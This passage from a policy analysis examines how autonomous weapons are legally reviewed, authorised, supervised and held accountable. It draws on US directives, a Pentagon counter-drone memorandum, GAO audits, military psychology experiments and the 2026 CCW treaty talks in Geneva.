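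A retrained classifier can have a better average score than the old one and still be more dangerous in some places. Suppose testers show the munition 1,000 civilian vehicles, including ten ambulances. The old classifier mistakes ten vehicles of various kinds for targets, while the retrained one mistakes six, all of them ambulances. The false-match rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%, but the munition is now far more dangerous on the road to a hospital. Testers should therefore compare the two versions' results on each object and focus most on new kinds of error.

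Ten modest retrainings may also add up to a very different weapon, even though no single one looked substantial. The directive's wording deals with this fairly well because it sets the approved weapon, not the most recent version, as the baseline for comparison. But someone still has to make that comparison. The armed service that owns the weapon can consult a working group, created in 2023, that advises on whether a review is necessary. Officials must document a decision that a weapon falls under one of the exemptions, but the directive doesn't require them to document a decision that a change was too small to matter.

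### Weapons that learn after fielding

A weapon could also change without anyone proposing it. If 200 munitions each adjusted their classifiers using sensor data collected in flight, the force would soon have 200 different weapons, none exactly the same as the one reviewers examined. An enemy who understood the process might corrupt what the classifiers learn. The directive does not address this case directly. Its testing rules assume that people know when a change has occurred and can examine it before the next use.

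The safest option is to prohibit weapons from learning during use, as the campaign group Article 36 proposed. Engineers can instead collect data from many flights, retrain the classifier at a base, test it and then install the same version on every munition. Updates are slower this way, but reviewers have only one version to examine.

Reviewers could also approve a range of future updates in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, does this for software that uses AI. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe the changes it plans and how it will test them, and need not seek new approval for changes within that plan. For the munition, a plan might permit retraining on new pictures of approved vehicles but not adding a new class. The comparison is limited because doctors can often see when a device gives a wrong result, while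 nobody may see what a munition hit.

Any such plan depends on monitoring after fielding, because a change can trigger a new review only if someone notices it. There is reason to doubt that the Pentagon does enough of this monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

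### How Britain and Australia compare

Both countries have joined the Protocol, which requires them to carry out these reviews. British military lawyers advise at several points as a weapon moves through procurement. The Ministry of Defence described the process in a 2016 booklet but does not publish individual reviews. Since 2022, British policy has rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

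In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described its legal review as one control in a series that also includes design, testing, training, limits on the weapon's use and an evaluation afterwards. This approach suits weapons with adjustable rules better than a single examination does, because the reviewer can assume limits that will be enforced at a later stage. It works only if the people at that stage know what the reviewer assumed.

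Neither Britain nor Australia appears to have published a list of triggers as specific as the American one, or a requirement that three named officials sign. But Article 36 has no waiver for urgent need, so both countries can hurry a review for a war but cannot lawfully skip it. The American waiver also leaves the legal review in place, which narrows the practical difference, though a future secretary could abolish that requirement and a British minister could not.

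### Can a review be fast enough?

A slow review can cause harm by delaying a better classifier. Suppose the classifier in service causes two wrongful attacks a month and a retrained one would cause one. A six-month review then results in six additional wrongful attacks. But if the new version has a hidden fault and causes five a month, installing it untested would add 18 over the same period, unless somebody noticed sooner. On these invented numbers, skipping the review reduces harm on average only if fewer than a quarter of updates are faulty. A short review that catches most of the faults would be better than a six-month review or none.

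Defence against small drones is the best case for fast reviews. The drones are cheap and their makers change them often, so a counter-drone weapon that takes a year to approve may be designed for last year's models. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to shorten approvals for these weapons. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that lawyers should finish a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The military services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must use test results and clearances from other parts of the government, and may issue interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

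Some of this is sensible, because two services gain nothing by testing the same jammer twice in the same conditions, and passive sensors that cannot hurt anyone do not need a long legal study. The memorandum also does not change the existing rules on using counter-drone weapons. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, because they are supervised defences against objects.

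The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyers have their information, so it may give them enough time to read a complete set of test results. If the results leave out civilian aircraft or bad weather, the lawyers need more testing, but they may be tempted to accept incomplete results to meet the deadline. They should be able to pause the ten-day period whenever evidence is missing.

The memorandum is also likely to make officials more wary of rejecting a request. Anyone who does so must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. A corrected copy dated November 5 directs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. It also sends finished legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser before they reach the Pentagon's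 general counsel. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable, since officials can otherwise ignore it. But unless they record the risk of a hasty approval just as carefully, they have a personal reason to approve requests.

Defensive weapons can kill the wrong people too, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. Counter-drone weapons near an American base may operate in the same airspace as police helicopters and medical flights.

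Understaffing also slows reviews, and deadlines will not fix that. The GAO found that the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 steps in its plan were incomplete in April. The directive requires autonomous weapons that use AI to follow that plan. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Filling the seven vacant posts would probably speed up reviews with less risk than asking fewer questions.

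The counter-drone memorandum would be a poor model for the coastal munition, mainly because of its shared approvals. Under the memorandum, officials are to reuse existing documents for commanders who face "the same threat". That may be adequate for a jammer used at two similar bases. But one commander may face an enemy radar on an empty shore while another faces the same model in a crowded port, and an approval based on tests at the shore would give very little assurance about using the munition at the port.

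## Who authorises, supervises and answers for an area-wide rule?

Even after the coastal munition is approved for fielding, whoever holds release authority must order each mission and, if the munition destroys a clinic, may have to explain why. Suppose an army brigade wants to use it with the invented rule card, which allows attacks on one model of radar in a box of 96 square kilometres for two hours.

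### Before launch

If only the defense secretary could approve the mission, the radars would probably have moved before the answer came. Deveraux warns that keeping release authority so high would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. He proposes varying the level of authority by theatre and type of weapon. A joint task force or a division would control the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory. Brigades and even battalions could release less controversial ones.

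One of Deveraux's models is the American system for scatterable mines, which artillery or aircraft spread over the ground and which destroy themselves after a set time. The Army's 1998 manual on mine warfare let corps commanders delegate authority for artillery-delivered mines as far down as battalions if the mines lasted no more than 24 hours, but only as far as brigades if they lasted longer. Deveraux's own approval levels depend on depth and controversy, which are looser tests than duration. A nine-hour search of farmland just behind the front could need approval from a lower rank than a twenty-minute search of an empty shore far beyond it.

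The brigade must also obey the rules of engagement it receives from above, which it may tighten but not loosen. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, proposes governing autonomous weapons with three commands that air-defence crews already use. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The column would require "hold" in central Tehran, so that a human authorises each attack, and allow "tight" or "free" in the Taiwan Strait.

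Soldiers know these commands, and the column is right that authority should depend on the surroundings. But the commands set only the standard of identification, not the size of the area, the length of the search or the number of attacks. "Weapons free" would also be reckless among merchant ships, because few of them would have been identified as friendly. The Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes, though the column assumes that a war would clear most merchant ships from it.

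A legal adviser then examines the plan. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but an adviser cannot veto an attack. If the target is a named building, the adviser can ask about that building, but for the coastal munition the useful questions are what else in the area could emit a matching signal, how old the survey is, and what happens if the link fails. The adviser has to ask these questions before launch, because nobody will consult a lawyer about the particular radar the munition selects.

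Staff also mark restrictive fire areas, inside which units may not exceed stated limits on fire without permission from the headquarters that drew the area. Deveraux suggests using these to keep autonomous weapons out of dense city centres. A gun crew can check an updated map before each shot, but a munition in flight uses the map it had at launch. If the division draws a new zone around a refugee column at 14:30, a munition launched at 14:00 will apply the new limits only if someone can send it the change.

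### While the munition searches

How much a supervisor can see depends on the munition's sensors as well as its link. The coastal munition detects radio emissions, so even with a perfect link the operator learns only that a signal matched. To find out what is parked beside the radar, the operator needs a camera, probably on another drone.

Deveraux describes an easier case, in which small armed drones form a protective bubble over troops and ram enemy drones that enter it. An operator with a tablet can move the bubble or shut it down. If the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, the commander could release the operator from supervising the drones, because the operator might be needed in the fight. This is reasonable while the only targets are other drones, since a mistake would destroy only a machine. But a unit in that situation has probably called for helicopters, and Deveraux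 concedes that the drones may not be able to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones reliably.

Supervision also fails when matches come too quickly. In the earlier example of a busy area, the weapon matched nine lawful targets and 20 other objects. Suppose a group of munitions finds all 29 within ten minutes, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, so can check only 20 in that time. If the munitions need approval to attack, the other nine objects survive for now. If they attack unless someone stops them, nine attacks go ahead unchecked, and about six of those will be wrongful.

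*Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article about Ukraine, warns of this kind of failure, in which human oversight survives in name while there are more targets than any operator can review. Operators there are also targets. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. A force that short of people will find it hard to supervise its weapons closely, even if its policy requires it.

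Once the link fails, the operator can no longer change what the munition does. Under the rule card, it must stop searching after five minutes without contact. At 180 kilometres an hour it would cover 15 kilometres in that time, more than the length of the box, so it could still find and attack a radar. Staff can still hold back the second munition, keep friendly troops out of the area and send an aircraft to look. If they know about the clinic, they can try to warn the people there.

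### After the strikes

A single-use munition destroys itself and most of the evidence, and no pilot returns to describe what happened. Investigators therefore need whatever the munition transmitted before impact, the rule as staff loaded it, the software version, the survey and a log of the link. For strikes that nobody observes, Deveraux proposes a digital system to account for every munition launched, with surveillance flights afterwards to check what each one hit. Units would file a report each time they used such a weapon, and investigation teams would include technical experts.

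Deveraux also proposes a formal database of mishaps, modelled on the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. But people know something went wrong when an aircraft doesn't return, whereas a single-use munition never returns even from a successful mission, so the database would contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If munitions made ten wrongful strikes and staff inspected a random 30% of all strike sites, they would find about three. They should divide those three by the number of inspected strikes, because dividing by all strikes would make the weapon seem more than three times as safe as it is.

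The US military keeps aviation safety investigations separate from disciplinary ones so that witnesses can speak frankly, and this practice is also worth copying. A wrongful strike would need both kinds of investigation, because a safety investigation helps engineers fix a fault but doesn't tell a victim's family who was responsible.

A commander who sets a rule in order to kill civilians commits a war crime, whatever the weapon. Carelessness is harder to punish because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, although the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but this doesn't cover what a munition does, because a munition cannot commit a crime. National military law can still punish negligence as a breach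 of duty.

Penalties for mistaken strikes have been light even when people chose the target. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, and said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. It disciplined nobody for the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Bo (2025), a legal scholar, disputes the idea that mistakes in war, whether or not AI caused them, will always leave such gaps in accountability.

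A written rule could help to close the accountability gap because it records what the commander chose. Investigators can compare that choice with what the commander knew, which is easier than reconstructing a pilot's split-second decision. But engineers, testers, planners and lawyers all contributed to the rule too, and each can say that someone else approved it.

The state has fewer ways to avoid responsibility. Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do and, where appropriate, liable to pay compensation for violations. But victims can rarely sue a foreign government over combat. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the strike was still a mistake, there may have been no violation, in which case any payment to the victims or their families would be voluntary.

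### Do the four pillars limit breadth?

Deveraux groups these proposals under four "pillars" of responsible use, which are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

| Pillar | Main proposals | Effect on how broad a rule can be |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | One organisation owns doctrine and training; operators earn a formal qualification | None directly, though trained staff may choose narrower rules |
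| Authority | Divisions or task forces release the most controversial weapons, brigades or battalions the rest | Some, if a broader rule needs a higher rank |
| Restrictions | Possible bans on attacking people or easily confused vehicles; a planning checklist for each mission | Bans limit the target profile; the checklist makes staff state limits but sets no maximum |
| Accountability | Mission reports, investigations and a mishap database | None at launch, though lessons may narrow later rules |

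Deveraux suggests that the Army's artillery or aviation school could take charge of certification, and that operators could train as joint fires observers do, with classroom work followed by tests in simulated missions. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, announced after the monograph came out, now looks like another candidate. Some training material already exists. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes a program that cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, are testing in a philosophy course. It presents tactical problems and gives each decision an "ethical score" from a mathematical model of human reasoning. Such practice is valuable, but a good score in class is weak evidence that someone will judge well in war.

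The checklist would cover flight paths, the areas where a weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact. Staff could then refine the permitted targets for each phase of the battle, as they already do for artillery. They would also record the circumstances that justify using an autonomous weapon, such as poor communications or a lack of air support.

Deveraux's three-vehicle rule for supply routes is a good test of the whole framework. Even if a certified operator proposed the rule, a commander with release authority signed it, the staff completed the checklist and the unit filed its report on time, the munitions could still destroy three grain lorries. Only an outright ban, such as one on attacking wheeled vehicles, would prevent this. Deveraux says policy could include that ban, but prefers to leave most restrictions to commanders because sweeping ones would make the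 weapons less useful.

The framework has other weaknesses. Deveraux wants policy to affirm that planning by a trained and certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate human judgement. Policy would also define the "loop" so widely that no weapon could ever be outside human control, so the definition could not distinguish the dangerous ones. In the aerial minefield, the framework would treat the conditions that prevent supervision as reasons to do without it.

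So the pillars mostly record who chose a broad rule. Those records can still restrain people if they are written and read before launch. A commander who has to write down "nine hours without human contact" may reconsider, and a division headquarters that sees the form can refuse, but a report that arrives a week later is too late to affect the mission it describes.

### Is control in advance enough?

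Deveraux argues that humans control an autonomous weapon by designing it, setting its limits and deciding when to launch it. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who wrote the 2021 paper for CNAS, agrees. He holds that people have exercised appropriate judgement if the weapon's use follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. He thinks requiring human control of every later step would put an impractical burden on people in combat.

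The best support for this position is historical. In May 1943 the US military began using Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that detected German submarines by sound and steered itself towards them. Meanwhile, half of the American bombs that fell on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their aiming points. The bomber crews were present at the moment of attack but had very little control over what they hit. A munition that attacks only one model of radar can give its commander more control than those crews had, even if nobody is watching it.

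People making decisions during an engagement can also make mistakes when their equipment is working correctly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported it descending as if to attack. Work blames mental overload, because the crew was dealing with gunboats at the same time, and thinks better automation might have prevented the disaster.

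Hepworth and colleagues defend advance control by analogy with "mission command", a leadership style in which commanders explain their purpose, set limits on risk and trust subordinates to work out the details. They argue that "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners use, implies micromanaging machines and makes less sense as machines become more capable. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to depart from the plan. A lieutenant who finds a clinic beside the radar will realise that the commander did not want it destroyed, whereas the coastal munition can only check its conditions, all of which are met. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

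Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for judgement near the moment of attack by describing his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports but should not have made the decision.

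Ramos argues that software compares patterns while soldiers infer intentions. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling which depends on context that more data and computing power will not supply. He makes an exception for places with little clutter, such as the open ocean and high altitudes.

One reply is that Ramos had training, experience and three sources of information, and still got it wrong. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and thinks rationally. That criticism is fair when critics assume that human judgement is reliable. Bo answers that comparing real soldiers with idealised weapons is also flawed, because it credits the weapons with an accuracy that no one has ever achieved. Ramos's story offers a better defence than his general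 claim about computers, because he learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and could act on it. After a mistaken strike by a munition without a link, nobody would make such a call, and a second munition with the same rule might repeat the error.

A different objection would remain even if the weapons made very few errors. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that there are moral limits on how far people should systematise killing, and cites the role of systematic violence in colonial wars and genocide. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, takes nearly the opposite view in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, contending that experienced operators with proper control measures could use these weapons to make war more ethical. The moral objection is a serious reason to refuse weapons that seek out people, but it is less convincing against weapons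 that seek out radars, unless it also rules out much of what artillery already does.

In practice, Ramos and Deveraux disagree mainly about fighting on land. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea and in the air, and Deveraux expects the first ones to stay far from civilians. On land, Ramos is more persuasive, because too much can change between a person's last look and the strike. But a person near the moment of attack adds protection only if they have current information and enough time, and are willing to disagree with the machine.

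### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily "automation bias". The opposite tendency, to reject its advice even when it is good, is "algorithm aversion". The reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets and the Patriot crews' trust in their system both suggest automation bias. Recent experiments with military participants have produced more mixed results.

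*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the software's reasoning reduced the aversion. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), apparently about the same research, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but more detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias in this setting, but warned against relying too much on a single study.

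This is the best evidence available on soldiers who approve strikes, and it counts against the assumption that they will always approve whatever a machine recommends. It doesn't show that they can identify the machine's errors. A reviewer who distrusts all of the software's targets equally will reject correct ones as well as wrong ones. The finding about explanations also suggests that a clear explanation of a wrong target might make people more willing to approve it.

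*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Training may explain part of the difference, because West Point had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25. But the academy also selects its students, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection. The cadets were also not tested under the fatigue and stress of prolonged combat.

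Even good supervisors would struggle to make up for a rule that is too broad. Suppose an operator in the busy area stops half of the 20 wrongful attacks and mistakenly stops one in ten of the nine lawful ones. That leaves 10 wrongful attacks and about eight lawful ones, so the wrongful share falls from 69% to 55%. To bring it down to 2%, the operator would have to stop more than 99% of the wrongful attacks.

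Both experiments also concern advice that people can accept or reject. When an attack needs approval, a doubtful or distracted reviewer delays it. An operator supervising an autonomous weapon must intervene to stop an attack, so the same hesitation lets it go ahead. Neither experiment tested this kind of supervision, which American doctrine now anticipates.

### American oversight in 2026

The April 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates AI systems initiating actions while humans monitor them, but it also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, NDTV reports. It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for obeying the law, whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check whether the new one limits the size of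 the area such a system may cover.

The commander should be responsible, but that is not enough. A commander who only monitors may have to answer for attacks that happened too fast to assess. Existing policy could also miss the software involved, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute the lack of scrutiny of these systems to a presumption that they preserve human judgement. That presumption is harder to support if the software starts to initiate actions itself.

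In October the Government Accountability Office published its audit of the Pentagon's efforts on responsible AI, which included the survey of ten military projects. Officials from six projects said they had identified risks in using their systems in operations, according to KJZZ. That may be a good sign, since careful teams look for risks. More worrying, four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, which is also a concern because monitoring is how a headquarters would learn that weapons following a broad rule were hitting the wrong things.

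The office that should help these teams is short of staff, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill its vacant posts during a reorganisation. While the office's coordinating council was not meeting, four parts of the Pentagon ran into problems that shared advice could have eased, Military Times reports. The council still has no charter that sets how often it must meet. The Pentagon agreed to write one and to address the staffing, but had done neither by October 22.

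The new doctrine includes more on reducing civilian harm, but the Pentagon had already dismantled most of the units that did that work. Specialists like these would be needed to investigate strikes that nobody watched. Meanwhile, Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems in July, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

Hegseth argued in January that the danger of moving too slowly on military AI outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment". Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in a September letter that they were concerned officials had put speed ahead of governance. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define what each of its organisations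 is responsible for in AI.

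## What further limits are legislatures and treaty talks considering?

Neither the law of war nor the Pentagon's directive sets a maximum search area, time window or number of attacks for an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that a group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted these elements in September 2026, but they are not binding.

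The elements cover weapons like the coastal munition. According to a United Nations transcript of September 4, the group's chair said that a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose targets from a category, even if people defined that category. It does not count if people picked out a specific group, such as one formation. The American directive makes the same distinction. The chair added that classification depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed for, so a ship's gun with an automatic mode would apparently count even when its crew fires it by hand.

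The US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill on June 10. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons mainly to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also took substantial portions from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and its Republican majority accepted the result. The draft has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

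### Types of target

Negotiators in Geneva dropped a proposed limit on the kinds of object autonomous weapons may be used against. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to "restrict their use to military objects", but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC proposed restoring the restriction in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), as a limit to "military objectives by nature", which would exclude civilian vehicles in temporary military use. A weapon sent to attack a bus full of soldiers, for example, might reach the bus after it had returned to ordinary service.

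This restriction would not affect the coastal rule card, since the card's only target is a military radar. It would stop a commander from sending munitions after requisitioned lorries, even on a road that no civilian could reach. That is a real military disadvantage, but a modest one, because a person could still order an attack on a particular lorry. The restriction would not prevent false matches, because a commander could still lawfully aim at tanks with a heat-seeking profile that also matches tractors.

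The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. A munition could still attack a crewed tank, because the munition's target profile describes the tank.

Besides the difficulty of recognising surrender, the ICRC gives two reasons for a ban. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify the weapons. Both risks favour a complete ban over one limited to populated areas, because a weapon sold for use in an empty border zone can end up in a city.

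### Area, duration and number of attacks

The December draft called for states to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the scale of the operation", which covered the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks the weapon could make by itself. A planner could loosen the same four limits on the coastal rule card. A separate clause would have confined the weapon to "a defined perimeter".

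Under this wording, staff would have to fill in every field, which would rule out an open-ended search. But the draft set no numerical limits, so a commander could comply by entering very large values, as under the American directive. The Senate framework, as the Arms Control Association describes it, sets no maximum either.

A limit on the number of attacks also needs to specify what it applies to. If each munition may attack only once, a brigade that launches 200 of them can still make 200 attacks. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover everything launched under one order, but a headquarters could still issue several orders in an afternoon. A daily total for each unit would be harder to evade.

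The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would restrict breadth in a different way. The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. A commander could not send the coastal munition into an area that nobody had surveyed, though existing law on indiscriminate attacks arguably forbids that already. The July 2026 draft kept the prohibition and added a requirement that the weapon's functions be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, so a state would have needed evidence beyond its commander's confidence.

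Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped that clause and all four of its terms after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. It also dropped its references to ethics and weapon design, and it now mentions only the law of war where earlier drafts mentioned international law in general. Delegates disagreed about how much practical guidance remained. The chair said the report specified how people exercise control over a weapon, while Panama regretted the loss of some operational guidance.

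### Human supervision

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The difference matters for a munition without a communications link, because its commander can exercise judgement and care before launch, but it is much harder to argue that anyone controls the munition an hour after launch.

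Even the word "control" may require less than it seems to. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The December draft also called for a human to assess the legal obligations. In a Lieber Institute essay, Sari points out that this could mean either that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must make all of it. He accepts only the first reading, for the reason he gave against the ICRC's view of verification.

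The Senate draft has stricter equipment requirements. An autonomous weapon would have to let operators supervise it, give them adequate monitoring data, let them intervene or stop it, and have a fail-safe that enables manual control. Read literally, this would exclude any munition that nobody can contact after launch. It would have excluded the CAPTOR mine, although that was one of the safest weapons with a broad rule. The Geneva draft allowed either timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism, so a simple timer would have been enough.

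The coastal munition has a link, so it would probably satisfy the Senate's requirement until an enemy jammed the link. Congress most needs to clarify what the bill would require after that. If a weapon only has to include a link, commanders can plan missions in which they expect to lose contact. But the military couldn't use the weapon where it most wants autonomy if the link has to work throughout the attack. A sensible compromise would let munitions continue without contact only against targets and in areas that reviewers had approved for that purpose.

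The experts also considered who may change a target-selection rule during a mission. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the final session ended, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep a clause that let only humans change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. The clause would have stopped a munition from widening its own rule by learning in flight. France later listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report.

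### Reviews, records and reports

Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. This provision, like the American directive, would probably cover a retrained classifier but not a larger search area. France also listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to conduct these reviews.

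Under the Geneva draft, states would investigate their own mistakes through "effective internal mechanisms", but the draft did not require them to share their findings. The United States favours voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons, and India wants a forum where governments compare their practice. Such exchanges could spread good methods, but a government with something to hide would not volunteer it.

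The Senate draft goes further. It would require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Including near misses is a good idea, because a munition that locks on to an ambulance and then breaks off has revealed a fault without killing anyone. But the munition has to transmit its record before impact, so the record may be lost if the commander loses the link.

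The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, making it harder for a defense secretary to abolish. It assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to discourage these weapons. Its draft prohibits using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

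### Why the Geneva talks stopped short of a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already requires human judgement where it is needed, and that no fixed standard could suit every weapon. For example, a counter-drone gun under attack may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. American delegates also fear that new limits would handicap their forces against enemies who ignore those limits. Russia sees no convincing case for further restrictions, thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wants each state to decide how its people control them.

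The United States is right that settings vary, but that is a better reason to set different limits for different settings than to set none. The CCW's mine rules already do this, with stricter requirements for mines scattered from a distance than for mines inside a fenced and guarded field. Governments could allow long searches in deep water and only short ones near towns. The worry that enemies will cheat is harder to answer, because it depends on whether anyone could detect the cheating.

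Austria wants a treaty that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons and stops states from each interpreting the law in their own way. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate and accused some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Switzerland also favoured a binding agreement but was open to combining it with political commitments.

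The CCW's five-yearly review conference met from November 16 to the early hours of November 21. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

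The compromise gives the experts two more years. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, Anews reports, but members would not have to accept that recommendation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

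The mandate is a modest advance on the earlier one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but any state can still veto the outcome. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, and 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October for a resolution that called for negotiations. Campaigners against anti-personnel mines went outside the CCW in the 1990s, when it produced weaker rules than they wanted. Their treaty now binds most of the world, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and five European states near Russia have recently left. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned that moving the subject out of the CCW could deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers might still discourage sales and stigmatise the worst uses, but it would not limit the rules that those powers' commanders set.

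### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also restrict how customers use its products. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside the Maven system during the Iran war, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to the Lieber Institute, that agreement referred to existing policy on human control.

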